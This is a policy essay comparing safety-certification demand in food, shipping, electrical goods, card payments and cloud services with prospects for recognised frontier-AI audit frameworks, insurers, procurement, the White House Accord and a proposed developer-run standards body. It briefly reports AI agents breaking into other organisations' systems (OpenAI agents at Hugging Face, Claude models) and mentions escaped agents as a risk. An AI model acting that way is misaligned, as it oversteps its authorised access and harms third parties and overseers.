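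Developers' own incident reports would also be a poor basis for comparison, because a certified developer with good reporting channels may record more incidents than a careless one that doesn't notice its own. A better measure would be the number of faults that outside inspectors find when they check certified and uncertified developers for the same things in the same way.

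## What makes buyers demand safety certificates in other industries?

Supermarkets made safety certificates a condition of sale without waiting for comparisons of this kind. Henson's *Lessons from Private Food Safety Standards as a Governance Mechanism*, a background paper for the World Bank, argues that private food standards spread because they gave large retailers and restaurant chains the protection they wanted at a lower cost, and that the standards did not have to control hazards better than the alternatives. If this is right, buyers may insist on a certificate even when there is little evidence for it, and their demand depends mostly on who pays when something goes wrong.

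### Liability for other people's food

Much of British retailers' interest in their suppliers' hygiene comes from one section of one law. Listeria in cheese, salmonella in eggs and botulism in yoghurt caused public outcries in the late 1980s, according to the trade journalist Lyddon. The Caterer's *Due diligence* explains that the main food safety offences are "absolute", meaning that the prosecution does not have to show intent. A court could therefore convict a supermarket for selling contaminated soup that another company had made.

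Section 21 of the *Food Safety Act 1990* gives the supermarket a defence if it can prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. For some offences, a shop that neither prepared nor imported the food can prove this in two simpler ways, one of which depends on whose name the food is sold under.

Suppose a factory sells the same contaminated soup under its own brand and under a supermarket's. To defend itself over the factory's brand, the supermarket has to show that somebody else was at fault and that it did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that it was committing an offence. It does not have to prove that the food was checked. For the supermarket's own label, the Act requires it to show that somebody else was at fault, that it had no reason to suspect a problem, and that it either carried out all reasonable checks or reasonably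 relied on the factory's.

The section does not mention certificates, and a court decides what was reasonable in the circumstances. A retailer might well lose if its only evidence was an old certificate from an auditor it knew nothing about. But a recent independent audit is much better evidence than a supplier's word. In *Initial Impact of the Food Safety Act*, Wheelock (1991) called the defence the Act's significant innovation and linked it to the growth of own-label products and quality management systems.

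European law moved in a similar direction. A 1985 directive made producers pay for harm from defective products even if they had not been careless, but it exempted unprocessed farm produce. Verbruggen recounts that only Finland, Greece, Luxembourg and Sweden had chosen to drop the exemption before the European Union abolished it in 1999 in response to the crisis over BSE (mad cow disease).

Retailers also wanted to protect their reputations. FAO, the United Nations food agency, describes private standards as a way for firms to insure themselves against food scares, since recalls and bad publicity reduce later sales. A supermarket that puts its name on thousands of products is especially exposed, because customers who fall ill from one product may stop buying the others.

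### How suppliers came to pay for the audits

At first, retailers wrote their own standards and accepted suppliers' assurances based on self-assessment or consultants' visits. Henson explains that these assurances were no longer enough once major British retailers needed a due-diligence defence, so the retailers sent their own inspectors. Henson and Humphrey, in *Understanding the Complexities of Private Standards in Global Agri-Food Chains*, date many of these company standards to the early 1990s.

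Inspecting every supplier was expensive, particularly as retailers bought more food from abroad. It also slowed down changing suppliers, because a retailer had to inspect and approve a new factory before buying from it. This must have weakened retailers' negotiating position, which depended on being able to switch suppliers.

Meanwhile, the scares continued. Besides BSE, Hoffmann and Harder mention dioxin in Belgian animal feed and a 1993 *E. coli* outbreak at the American burger chain Jack in the Box that made more than 600 people ill and killed four children. Shared standards appeared over the following decade. *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* dates SQF to 1994, the British Retail Consortium's standard (now BRCGS) to 1998 and IFS to 2003. Under these standards, an independent auditor could inspect a factory once for several retailers, and the factory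 paid. Some larger retailers had invested heavily in their own inspectors and took longer to give them up.

Henson argues that competing supermarkets cooperate on safety certification because they did not regard safety as something to compete on. Advertising one shop's food as safer could make customers nervous about food in general. GLOBALG.A.P., for example, forbids labels that tell shoppers a product is certified. This explanation is broadly convincing, but there are exceptions. Henson and Humphrey's earlier paper describes German supermarkets making rival claims about how well they controlled pesticides, after reports of excessive residues in fruit and vegetables.

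Because there were several shared standards, a factory with several customers could still need several audits. Henson puts the cost of a second certificate for a larger supplier in the tens of thousands of dollars, much of it recurring every year. Retailers bore this cost only indirectly, which may help explain why they took so long to deal with it. GFSI began work in 2000. Seven years later, at an industry meeting in Shanghai, seven retailers, including Walmart, Carrefour and Tesco, agreed not to require further audits of suppliers certified under any of four benchmarked schemes, as the trade news site Just Food reported. The Government of Manitoba's *Global Food Safety Initiative (GFSI)* dates the agreement to 2007 but counts eight retailers, adding the Swedish chain ICA.

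The agreement concerned which certificates these retailers would accept, but did not oblige suppliers to have one. On 4 February 2008, Wal-Mart (2008) announced that it would require certification from companies that supplied its American shops with own-label products and other foods such as produce, meat, fish and ready-to-eat meals. Suppliers had to complete initial certification between July and December 2008 and be fully certified by July 2009. The Associated Press' *Wal-Mart embraces food safety standards* (2008) said the rule would affect thousands of factories worldwide and described the other foods as items without major brand names.

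That choice of products fits Henson's account, because customers would tend to blame Walmart for a bad own-label pie and the manufacturer for a bad branded one. But the British Act did not apply to Walmart's American shops, so the due-diligence defence cannot be the whole explanation. In its press release, Walmart cited leadership in food safety and its customers' expectations of quality. Whatever the motive, a factory that refused risked losing the largest grocer in the United States as a customer.

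Henson and Humphrey distinguish between setting a standard and adopting it. The organisations that write private standards cannot make anyone follow them, but a supermarket that adopts one can. A scheme without enough adopters has little influence on the market, even if a government runs it. The US Department of Agriculture aligned its farm audits with the produce industry's requirements so that more buyers would accept them, but *Buyers' Reluctance Toward USDA GAP Audit Programs* (2025) found that many buyers still hesitated. They thought the audits were too lenient, distrusted their quality, or objected to their lack of GFSI benchmarking. Some of the hesitation was circular, since buyers also mentioned that suppliers rarely asked them to accept these audits.

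Retailers can withdraw their acceptance too. According to Henson, some now doubt that GFSI's recognised standards are equivalent, particularly in how auditors apply them, and have gone back to requiring a specific standard or adding their own requirements. He links this to GFSI's decision to acknowledge government schemes such as China's. Suppliers again pay for the extra audits, so the retailers lose little by being cautious.

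### Demand without a supermarket

In other industries, the pressure has come from insurers, payment networks and business customers.

| Industry | Who bears the loss | Who has bargaining power | What refusal costs the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-label food | The retailer, as well as the people who fall ill | Large retailers with a choice of suppliers | A major customer |
| Shipping | Insurers of hulls and cargo | Insurers and lenders | Insurance, and often finance and cargo |
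| Electrical goods | Fire insurers and building owners | Insurers at first, later regulators and retailers | Access to many shops and building projects |
| Card payments | Largely the banks that issue cards | Card networks | Fines, and eventually the ability to take cards |
| Cloud services | Business customers | Large customers over small suppliers, but rarely over the biggest cloud firms | Contracts, or months of separate security reviews |

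Ship classification began with insurers in eighteenth-century London. An underwriter at Edward Lloyd's coffee house might have to price the risk of a voyage by a ship he had never seen. In 1760, customers of the coffee house formed a society to publish a register that graded ships' hulls and equipment. Shipowners came to think the grades unfair and started a rival register in 1799. The two registers competed until both ran short of money and merged in 1834.

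Shipowners pay classification societies to survey their ships, and an insurance policy on a hull commonly ends if the ship loses its class, the society's certification. Since lenders want insured collateral, an owner who refuses a survey may also have trouble with the bank. But owners can choose their society, and some used to switch to avoid an expensive repair. The leading societies eventually agreed on rules that require a ship to make its overdue repairs even if it switches. Without such a rule, insurers would have been relying on the most lenient surveyor.

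Fire insurers had a similar problem when electric lighting spread. An insurer that covered a Chicago warehouse would pay if the wiring caught fire, but had not chosen the wiring and probably could not judge its safety. In 1894, the engineer William Merrill used money from insurers to set up a laboratory in the city to test electrical products, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The insurers had no contracts with manufacturers, so they could only reach them through building owners who wanted cover. This probably gave them less influence than a supermarket has by dealing directly with its suppliers. Demand for testing grew much stronger as electrical codes and workplace rules began to call for tested equipment, and large retailers now often ask for a mark from UL or a similar laboratory.

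Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can impose requirements more directly. When criminals steal card numbers from a shop, the banks that issued the cards have to replace the cards and bear much of the loss from fraud, because the law limits what cardholders can lose. Without rules from the networks, the shop might pay little for its carelessness. The networks therefore require the banks that process shops' payments to make those shops comply with the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. If a shop does not comply, the network can fine its bank, and the bank's contract usually lets it recover the fine from the shop.

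The card networks used to run separate security programmes, so shops that took several kinds of card faced overlapping requirements. In 2004 the networks issued one shared standard. This harmonisation was much easier for a handful of networks than it would have been for the food industry, which has hundreds of standards and thousands of buyers. The largest merchants need a detailed annual assessment, usually by an outside assessor, while most small shops fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Losing card payments would nearly put an online shop out of business, so even shops that only fill in the questionnaire have a reason to comply.

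Cloud services have no equivalent of Visa, so each customer asks for evidence separately. A company that stores payroll records with a cloud firm must answer to its own staff, and perhaps a regulator, if the records leak, so it commonly asks the firm for an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. SOC 2 is an American accountancy framework under which an independent accountant examines a firm's controls over security and, if the firm chooses, related subjects such as privacy. The fuller type of SOC 2 report covers how the controls worked over several months and lists the accountant's tests and any failures. A customer who reads it can learn more than they would from a certificate.

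A bank can easily refuse to buy from a new software company that has neither document. It has much less power over a giant cloud firm, but those firms get audited too, because thousands of customers would otherwise send questionnaires or ask to visit the data centres. Buyers don't have to be individually powerful if enough of them want the same thing and answering once is less work for the seller. But customers don't all want the same document, so many suppliers end up paying for both.

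### When demand is strong enough

A few conditions recur in these industries:

- Somebody other than the seller expects to pay for failures, or to take the blame for them.
- That party can withhold something the seller needs, such as shelf space, insurance or card payments. Many smaller buyers with the same request can have a similar effect.
- Relying on a shared assessor is cheaper for the buyer than checking every seller, especially if sellers pay the assessor.
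- Failures are frequent enough for buyers to take them seriously, and people can usually trace them to a product or company.

Buyers also share a standard more easily when they don't compete on it. Henson doubts that environmental standards in food will spread as safety standards did, partly because companies use them to make their products stand out and partly because he sees no comparable commercial case for retailers.

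Households buying food in the United States around 1900 lacked most of these advantages. Hoffmann and Harder describe how railways and refrigerated wagons had moved meat-packing from local businesses to centres such as Chicago, beyond the reach of the institutions that used to manage its risks. A 1906 government report found workers without soap and meat on filthy floors. Milk sellers watered their milk and coloured it to look richer. A family in another state could not inspect the slaughterhouse, would have struggled to prove which meal had made them ill, and bought too little for a packer to notice if they stopped. Congress passed the Meat Inspection Act and the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, and meat packers who sold across state lines had to submit to federal inspection whether or not their customers asked for it.

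The later private demand for certificates did not replace law of this kind. Henson finds few if any cases of private food standards developing where regulation was weak, and in Britain the law had given retailers a reason to want such standards. Regulators can also add to demand by rewarding certified businesses. Britain's Food Standards Agency inspects farms less often if they belong to approved assurance schemes. Henson cites an estimate that without this arrangement the agency would have needed 17,458 more inspections in 2018/19, at a cost of $4.5 million.

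## Who would demand recognised frameworks for frontier AI?

GFSI's recognition matters to factories mainly because large retailers can turn away suppliers without a recognised certificate and usually find others. A bank would find it harder to turn away a frontier AI developer, because it has only a handful of others to choose from and may have built its own software around the model it already uses. For this arrangement to work in frontier AI, somebody would need power similar to the retailers' and a reason to use it.

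| | Own-label food | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Thousands of factories | A handful of developers |
| Buyers | A few very large retailers | Huge numbers of businesses, public bodies and individuals, many of whom buy through a few cloud platforms |
| Inspection by buyers | Possible: retailers once did it themselves | Hard: few buyers have the expertise, and developers keep important details confidential |
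| Changing supplier | Fairly easy if the new factory has a certificate | Few alternatives, plus the work of adapting software |
| Contract terms | The retailer usually sets them | The developer usually sets them |
| Failures | Common enough for buyers to fear them | Errors are common, but the worst accidents have not happened |
| Who gets hurt | Mostly the retailer's own customers | Customers when a model makes ordinary errors, mostly other people in a severe accident |

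*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit the company's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a bank pays $2 million a year and a mistake by the model costs it $30 million, it can recover no more than $2 million. Other developers offer comparable terms, and even large companies accept them because the practical alternative is to do without frontier AI. The cap gives the bank good reason to want proof that the model is reliable, but the bank has little power to insist on it.

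### People who are not customers

Unsafe food mostly harms a supermarket's own shoppers, but a severe AI accident could mainly harm people who never bought anything from the developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the two companies had no contract, as CSIS points out, so Hugging Face had had no chance to require a certificate. Hugging Face later asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million in computing power for community defences. According to CSIS's account in September, OpenAI had not agreed.

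An example with invented numbers shows how little of the benefit of certification might reach customers. Suppose that a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and that certification would halve this chance. The developer's 1,000 customers together would bear 1% of the harm, which is $100 million, or $100,000 each. Each customer's expected gain from certification is

$$0.005\times \$100{,}000=\$500\text{ a year},$$

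while society's is

$$0.005\times \$10\text{ billion}=\$50\text{ million a year}.$$

The customers together gain $500,000. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, so customers who split the bill would lose money, even though society would gain up to 50 times the cost of the audit. Each customer's $500 gain would also hardly cover a lawyer's fee for adding a clause to the contract.

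Now suppose the developer also has a 20% yearly chance of a long outage that would cost its customers $20 million in total. Halving that chance would save them $2 million a year, or $2,000 each. The customers would gain four times as much from better reliability as from a lower risk of catastrophe, even though the lower risk of catastrophe would benefit society far more.

Customers might bear more than 1% of the harm, for instance by losing a service they depended on if a government shut the developer down after an accident. If they bore 10%, together they would gain $5 million a year, easily enough to pay for the audit. Each would still gain only $5,000, so someone would have to organise them.

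### What business customers ask for

In its announcement of Appia, the Linux Foundation claimed that companies in the AI supply chain already require evidence of trustworthy AI in contracts and when assessing suppliers, but gave no figures. BSI cites a FocalData survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them, Biometric Update reports. BSI sells such validation, and a manager could easily trust a validated tool more without being willing to pay more for it or reject an unvalidated one. In BSI's own research, only 28% of business leaders knew which data sources had gone into training or running their AI models. If that is accurate, most buyers don't know some basic facts about the AI they have bought.

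Better evidence comes from what customers have obtained. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all promise to protect business customers against intellectual property claims, according to CSIS. Customers presumably feared that copyright owners would sue them, and the suppliers competed to reassure them. The promises do not cover bodily injury, employment discrimination or cyberattacks carried out with AI.

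Customers also seem to care about privacy. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* calls slow by the company's standards. The reasons it gives include problems over how long Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model, the unpopularity of some other models and strong competition from OpenAI, but not the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July. This is one commentator's reading, and nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without the break-ins. But it fits the invented example, in which customers react mainly to problems that affect them.

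Requests about privacy, accuracy and legal compliance have some bearing on severe risks. Access controls that protect a bank's records can also make model weights harder to steal, and good logs kept for one purpose can serve another. But a customer could get satisfactory answers to all these requests without learning whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

### Cloud platforms

Cloud platforms that resell models are the nearest equivalent to supermarkets in this market. More than 100,000 business customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, according to the website Parameter. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock market listing, warns that the big cloud companies could favour their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity. A platform that influential could presumably also refuse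 to list a model whose developer had no recognised certificate. One negotiation would then benefit all the platform's customers, including those too small to negotiate for themselves.

However, the platforms also have a financial interest in the developers. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi. Amazon's first $8 billion investment in Anthropic was worth $60.6 billion by February, Parameter reports. If Amazon removed Claude from its catalogue over a missing certificate, it would damage its own investment and one of its largest customers. Amazon would also struggle to justify a rule that it did not apply to its own models. There is little public evidence that any platform requires an audit for severe risks.

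Resale also creates a safety problem. Anthropic says in the filing that identity checks on customers vary with how they get access. An attacker whom Anthropic had refused might therefore get access through a less careful reseller, and an audit of Anthropic's own service would not reveal this. A common baseline would have to cover the channels through which customers reach a model.

### Governments as customers

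A government is an unusual customer because it also answers to people who didn't buy the product but would be harmed by it. In the example, it has reason to care about the full $50 million. The official who buys software for the health ministry may not, because the ministry doesn't pay for catastrophes elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for areas such as health and defence only from developers that have passed an audit of a specified scope and assurance level by suitably accredited auditors. They also want governments to insist that frontier developers have explicit insurance for AI risks. Current practice seems much more modest. Faveri and colleagues found that American state legislation on AI mostly dealt with the public sector's own use of AI, and that most of these measures added procurement requirements. Such rules are more likely to concern unfair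 decisions about benefits or jobs than stolen model weights.

Procurement could still be a good way to start, since a ministry can change its purchasing rules without regulating the whole industry. But it gives governments no influence over developers that do not sell to them.

### Insurers

Insurers have a direct interest in preventing losses because they pay for them. The Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers also want to offer lower premiums to win customers, and that reducing risk is the most direct way to cut premiums. It bases this argument partly on car insurers, which have offered safety training and monitored driving.

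Many insurers have so far tried to avoid covering AI risks. CSIS cites a report by The Information that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that some insurers use standard wording that removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout to date as limited.

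Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* argues that insurers' reluctance to cover AI could help. If companies can't insure a use of AI, they may not adopt it, and AI suppliers will then want clear safety standards that satisfy insurers. This seems plausible for everyday errors, but for severe accidents it depends on whether an insurer would ever agree to cover them.

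A few specialist insurers do sell policies for AI, and they examine what they insure. Munich Re agrees an error rate or accuracy target with the customer and pays if the model does worse. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) lists bias tests, human oversight procedures, model documentation and evaluation results among what underwriters now request. Insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely a model is to make errors, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls a de facto audit. Evaluation results could include tests for dangerous capabilities, but the other requests mostly concern failures a customer would notice in ordinary use.

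The amounts are too small for much more. These policies pay out at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI was reportedly insured for up to $300 million against emerging AI risks in October 2025. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the biggest companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. In the invented example, if certification halved the risk, an insurer that had sold the developer a $50 million policy would save an expected $250,000 a year, which is less than the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. With a $300 million policy, the insurer would save an expected $1.5 million a year, which might pay for an AAL-2 audit. Both figures assume that the policy covers the accident. According to Bloomberg Law, some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, and this could rule out most frontier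 models.

Insurers are wary of larger policies partly because one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. They also lack information about the models. CSIS cites the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models because developers restricted access to them and public model tests had become too easy. An audit against a common baseline could provide some of the missing information, which is probably the best reason to expect insurers to support one.

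People disagree about whether insurers would use the information to improve safety. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on the OECD's AI site, cites cyber insurers, who send applicants long questionnaires and charge less for good security. But a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, summarised by CSIS, found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Their study deserves more weight than the general claim that questionnaires work, because it examines what insurers did. CSIS argues that AI insurers could do better if they had auditable standards and shared incident data from the start. That seems right, but the cyber market went about 20 years without developing either.

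### Investors

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Nearly a third of the 335-page document is about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This does not seem to have deterred investors, since Bloomberg Law mentions reports of orders for six times as many shares as were available. If an investor had refused to buy without an extra audit, another would have bought the shares instead.

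Anthropic also has little need to give in to new shareholders. thezvi notes that it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a single share, held by a company the founders control, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An independent trust can choose a majority of the board, so pressure for stricter audits could in principle come from the trust, but not from the new shareholders.

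Investors' interests only partly match the public's. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, however much damage the company does. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. Large pension funds might be an exception, because they own shares in thousands of companies, many of which would suffer in a major cyberattack. They would therefore bear some of the harm that an ordinary shareholder in Anthropic could ignore.

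### Developers as customers

Developers already pay for or allow outside tests without a buyer forcing them to. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer may do this to find a fault before it causes an expensive incident, to reassure hesitant customers, or to obtain evidence that would help it in court. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted embedded evaluators.

This demand is real, but it is for findings about one company, on questions the developer has chosen or negotiated, and it doesn't require a certificate that other people recognise. A frontier developer that invites one team a year to examine severe risks doesn't face the duplicate audits that make recognition useful to a cheese factory. Developers have more to gain from mutual recognition where they already face repeated demands, such as security questionnaires and overlapping legal requirements, which may be why OpenAI's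 letter to Newsom concerned state rules. Mutual recognition of severe-risk audits becomes valuable only once at least two parties insist on them.

### Substitutes for market demand

If buyers will not ask for severe-risk audits, governments could require them. A mandate would cover developers whose customers are indifferent to audits and those with hardly any customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which has not prioritised releasing products. They also warn that a mandate could burden developers without improving safety much, and that existing rules contain few substantive standards to audit against. A common baseline could provide such standards.

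Mandates can create a market for assessment. BSI already has a competitor in DEKRA, which is preparing to assess the biometric systems covered by the EU's AI Act, according to Biometric Update. But the EU has postponed the deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, and companies that expect further delay have good reason to put off paying for an audit.

Governments could instead protect certified developers from lawsuits. In the invented example, an uncertified developer that had to pay for all the harm would face an expected cost of $100 million a year. If a certificate removed this liability, the developer would pay several million dollars for one even if the audit did not reduce the risk, and it would choose the most lenient auditor it could find. Demand for certificates would be very strong, but developers would want them for the legal protection rather than for safety. Even if certification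 did halve the risk, victims would bear the remaining $50 million a year in expected harm.

Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies "something for nothing" in this way. They think protection is easiest to justify when a user deliberately misuses a model and even the best precautions could not plausibly have prevented it. A safer rule would let a court treat a recent, thorough audit as some evidence of reasonable care, much as British courts can with food retailers, while still allowing the victim to show that the developer was careless.

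Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to inspect developers. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for it on the model of nuclear power, where a 1957 US law established government support for losses beyond what private insurers would cover. CSIS objects that reactors are few and in known places, while businesses everywhere run AI models. This objection is good for everyday errors but weaker for accidents that begin inside a developer, such as stolen weights or an escaped agent, because there are fewer frontier developers than reactors.

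The lack of cover is a bigger difficulty, because a law cannot usefully require a developer to buy a $10 billion policy that nobody sells. Governments could cover the largest losses, as CSIS recommends, or developers could pool money in a jointly owned insurer. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a strong reason to ask how carefully the others worked. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, a proposal from Oxford, recommends making insurance compulsory only for certain uses. It also recommends making developers pay for some kinds of harm even if they had not been careless, and expanding punitive damages to deal with catastrophes that no one can insure.

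Finally, whoever controls access to something a developer needs could require a certificate. CSIS explains that nearly all major oil terminals turn away tankers without liability insurance, so shipowners buy it. A cloud platform could likewise turn away uncertified frontier models, and a government that already restricts where companies may sell them could do the same. The Trump administration has used export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Access conditions can take effect quickly because a developer that doesn't meet them loses sales at once. But a platform could also use them against a competitor, and a government could use them against a company it disliked, so developers would need published criteria and a way to appeal.

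For severe risks, a mandate seems the most promising of these substitutes, because it does not depend on who buys from the developer or how much insurance is available. Procurement rules and access conditions could come sooner and give auditors practice before a mandate applied to everyone.

### Will demand grow without help?

There is a reasonable case that insurance will create demand for recognised frameworks. The incidents of 2026 have made AI accidents much easier for a company's board to imagine. More insurers may begin to use the AI exclusions they have filed, and companies that lose cover will look for evidence that persuades a specialist insurer to take them on. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. Insurers' requests for evidence from thousands of small companies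 could therefore eventually reach the few developers that supply them. Those developers would probably prefer to show everyone one audit than to answer each request separately, and at $1 million or so, it would cost them very little compared with the business at stake. Some people who make this argument would profit from the demand it predicts, including two of Brundage's co-authors, who work for an AI insurer, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

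Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still expect little demand for severe-risk audits. Customers, insurers and shareholders each bear only part of the harm from a severe failure and are more exposed to ordinary ones. The organisations most able to press developers have also invested in them. Careful developers may even put themselves at a disadvantage by acting alone. Anthropic warns investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An unreleased model can also cause a disaster before it has any customers to demand an audit.

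The sceptics have the better argument on severe risks, while the optimists are probably right about privacy, reliability and legal compliance. A scheme could try to use demand for privacy and reliability to support protection against severe risks, by recognising only frameworks that cover all three. A bank that wanted a recognised certificate for privacy or reliability would then also be asking for protection against the theft of model weights. But covering severe risks would add to the cost, and a rival scheme could leave them out and offer the bank everything it wanted for less. The bank would have little reason to refuse the cheaper certificate unless a regulator, an insurer or its own board had told it to accept only recognised ones.

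## Who should decide which AI safety frameworks count?

Somebody has to decide which frameworks to recognise before a regulator or anyone else can tell a bank to accept their certificates. GFSI does this for food, but as of early December 2026 no organisation does it for frontier AI. Three large developers want to set up a standards body. Some legislators would rather license private verifiers, and several governments have written their own requirements.

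### Leaving it to each company

Meta would leave the decision to each developer. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The company argues that no private or public body should govern AI and that each developer should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

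There is a reasonable case for letting each developer decide for itself. A developer knows more about its models than anyone else, and it can change its tests as soon as it learns of a new danger. Also, if five developers look for sabotage in different ways, one may find a method that works, whereas a mistake in a shared baseline would affect all five.

But a health ministry that buys from two of these developers would have to judge both frameworks itself. Developers can also drop commitments that become inconvenient, and people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a severe accident. Meta could reply that outsiders can still check a company that writes its own rules. Meta accepted outside auditors in an agreement it signed with the White House in September.

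### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. Its opening statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is close to Meta's position.

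The signatories promise four layers of control. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess it, and an independent committee of the board will receive reports from both.

The Accord contains very little about auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and agree on a scope that left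 out the main risks. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules on auditors, but her reading of the text seems right.

The six companies met US officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This order is a little odd, because a company could hire its auditor a month before settling the standards the auditor will check. It is also unclear whether the companies will share one set of standards or each write their own.

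The Accord could still lead to a common baseline. Its signatories promise to meet to set standards and best practices, and they accept that it may eventually make sense to put these steps into law. For now, a ministry told that a developer has complied with the Accord knows that the company hired an evaluator, but not whether to rely on the evaluator's findings.

### A standards body run by developers

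In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He suggested it could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, and compared it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need excellent technical staff and a lot of computing power.

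FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for brokers, inspects their firms, and can fine them or expel them from the business. Brokers fund it, and American law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

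The developers' plan so far includes neither an equivalent of the SEC nor compulsory membership. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). By early December, it had apparently not launched.

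The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed the idea, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

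SAFA would support outside tests of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and decide which auditors are qualified. It would also specify what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary commitments. This last task comes closest to writing a common baseline, although a baseline that starts from three companies' commitments could leave out anything that none of them has committed to.

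The working group has not settled whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests some frontier models, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. In July, CAISI's director resigned after three months in the job, leaving it without a permanent head, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*.

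SAFA's scope is also in dispute. The first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download. SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the criteria for this, so its founders could in effect decide when their competitors need an assessment.

### The case for self-regulation, and the case against

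Supporters argue, with good reason, that common standards would let a developer be careful without falling behind its rivals. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), on 30 November the company cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

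A body run by developers could also attract people who understand the models. The companies' candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. The companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. Both are well qualified, but METR assesses OpenAI and Anthropic, so Barnes could be advising the body that decides whether METR's assessments count. SAFA would need strict rules for such conflicts of interest.

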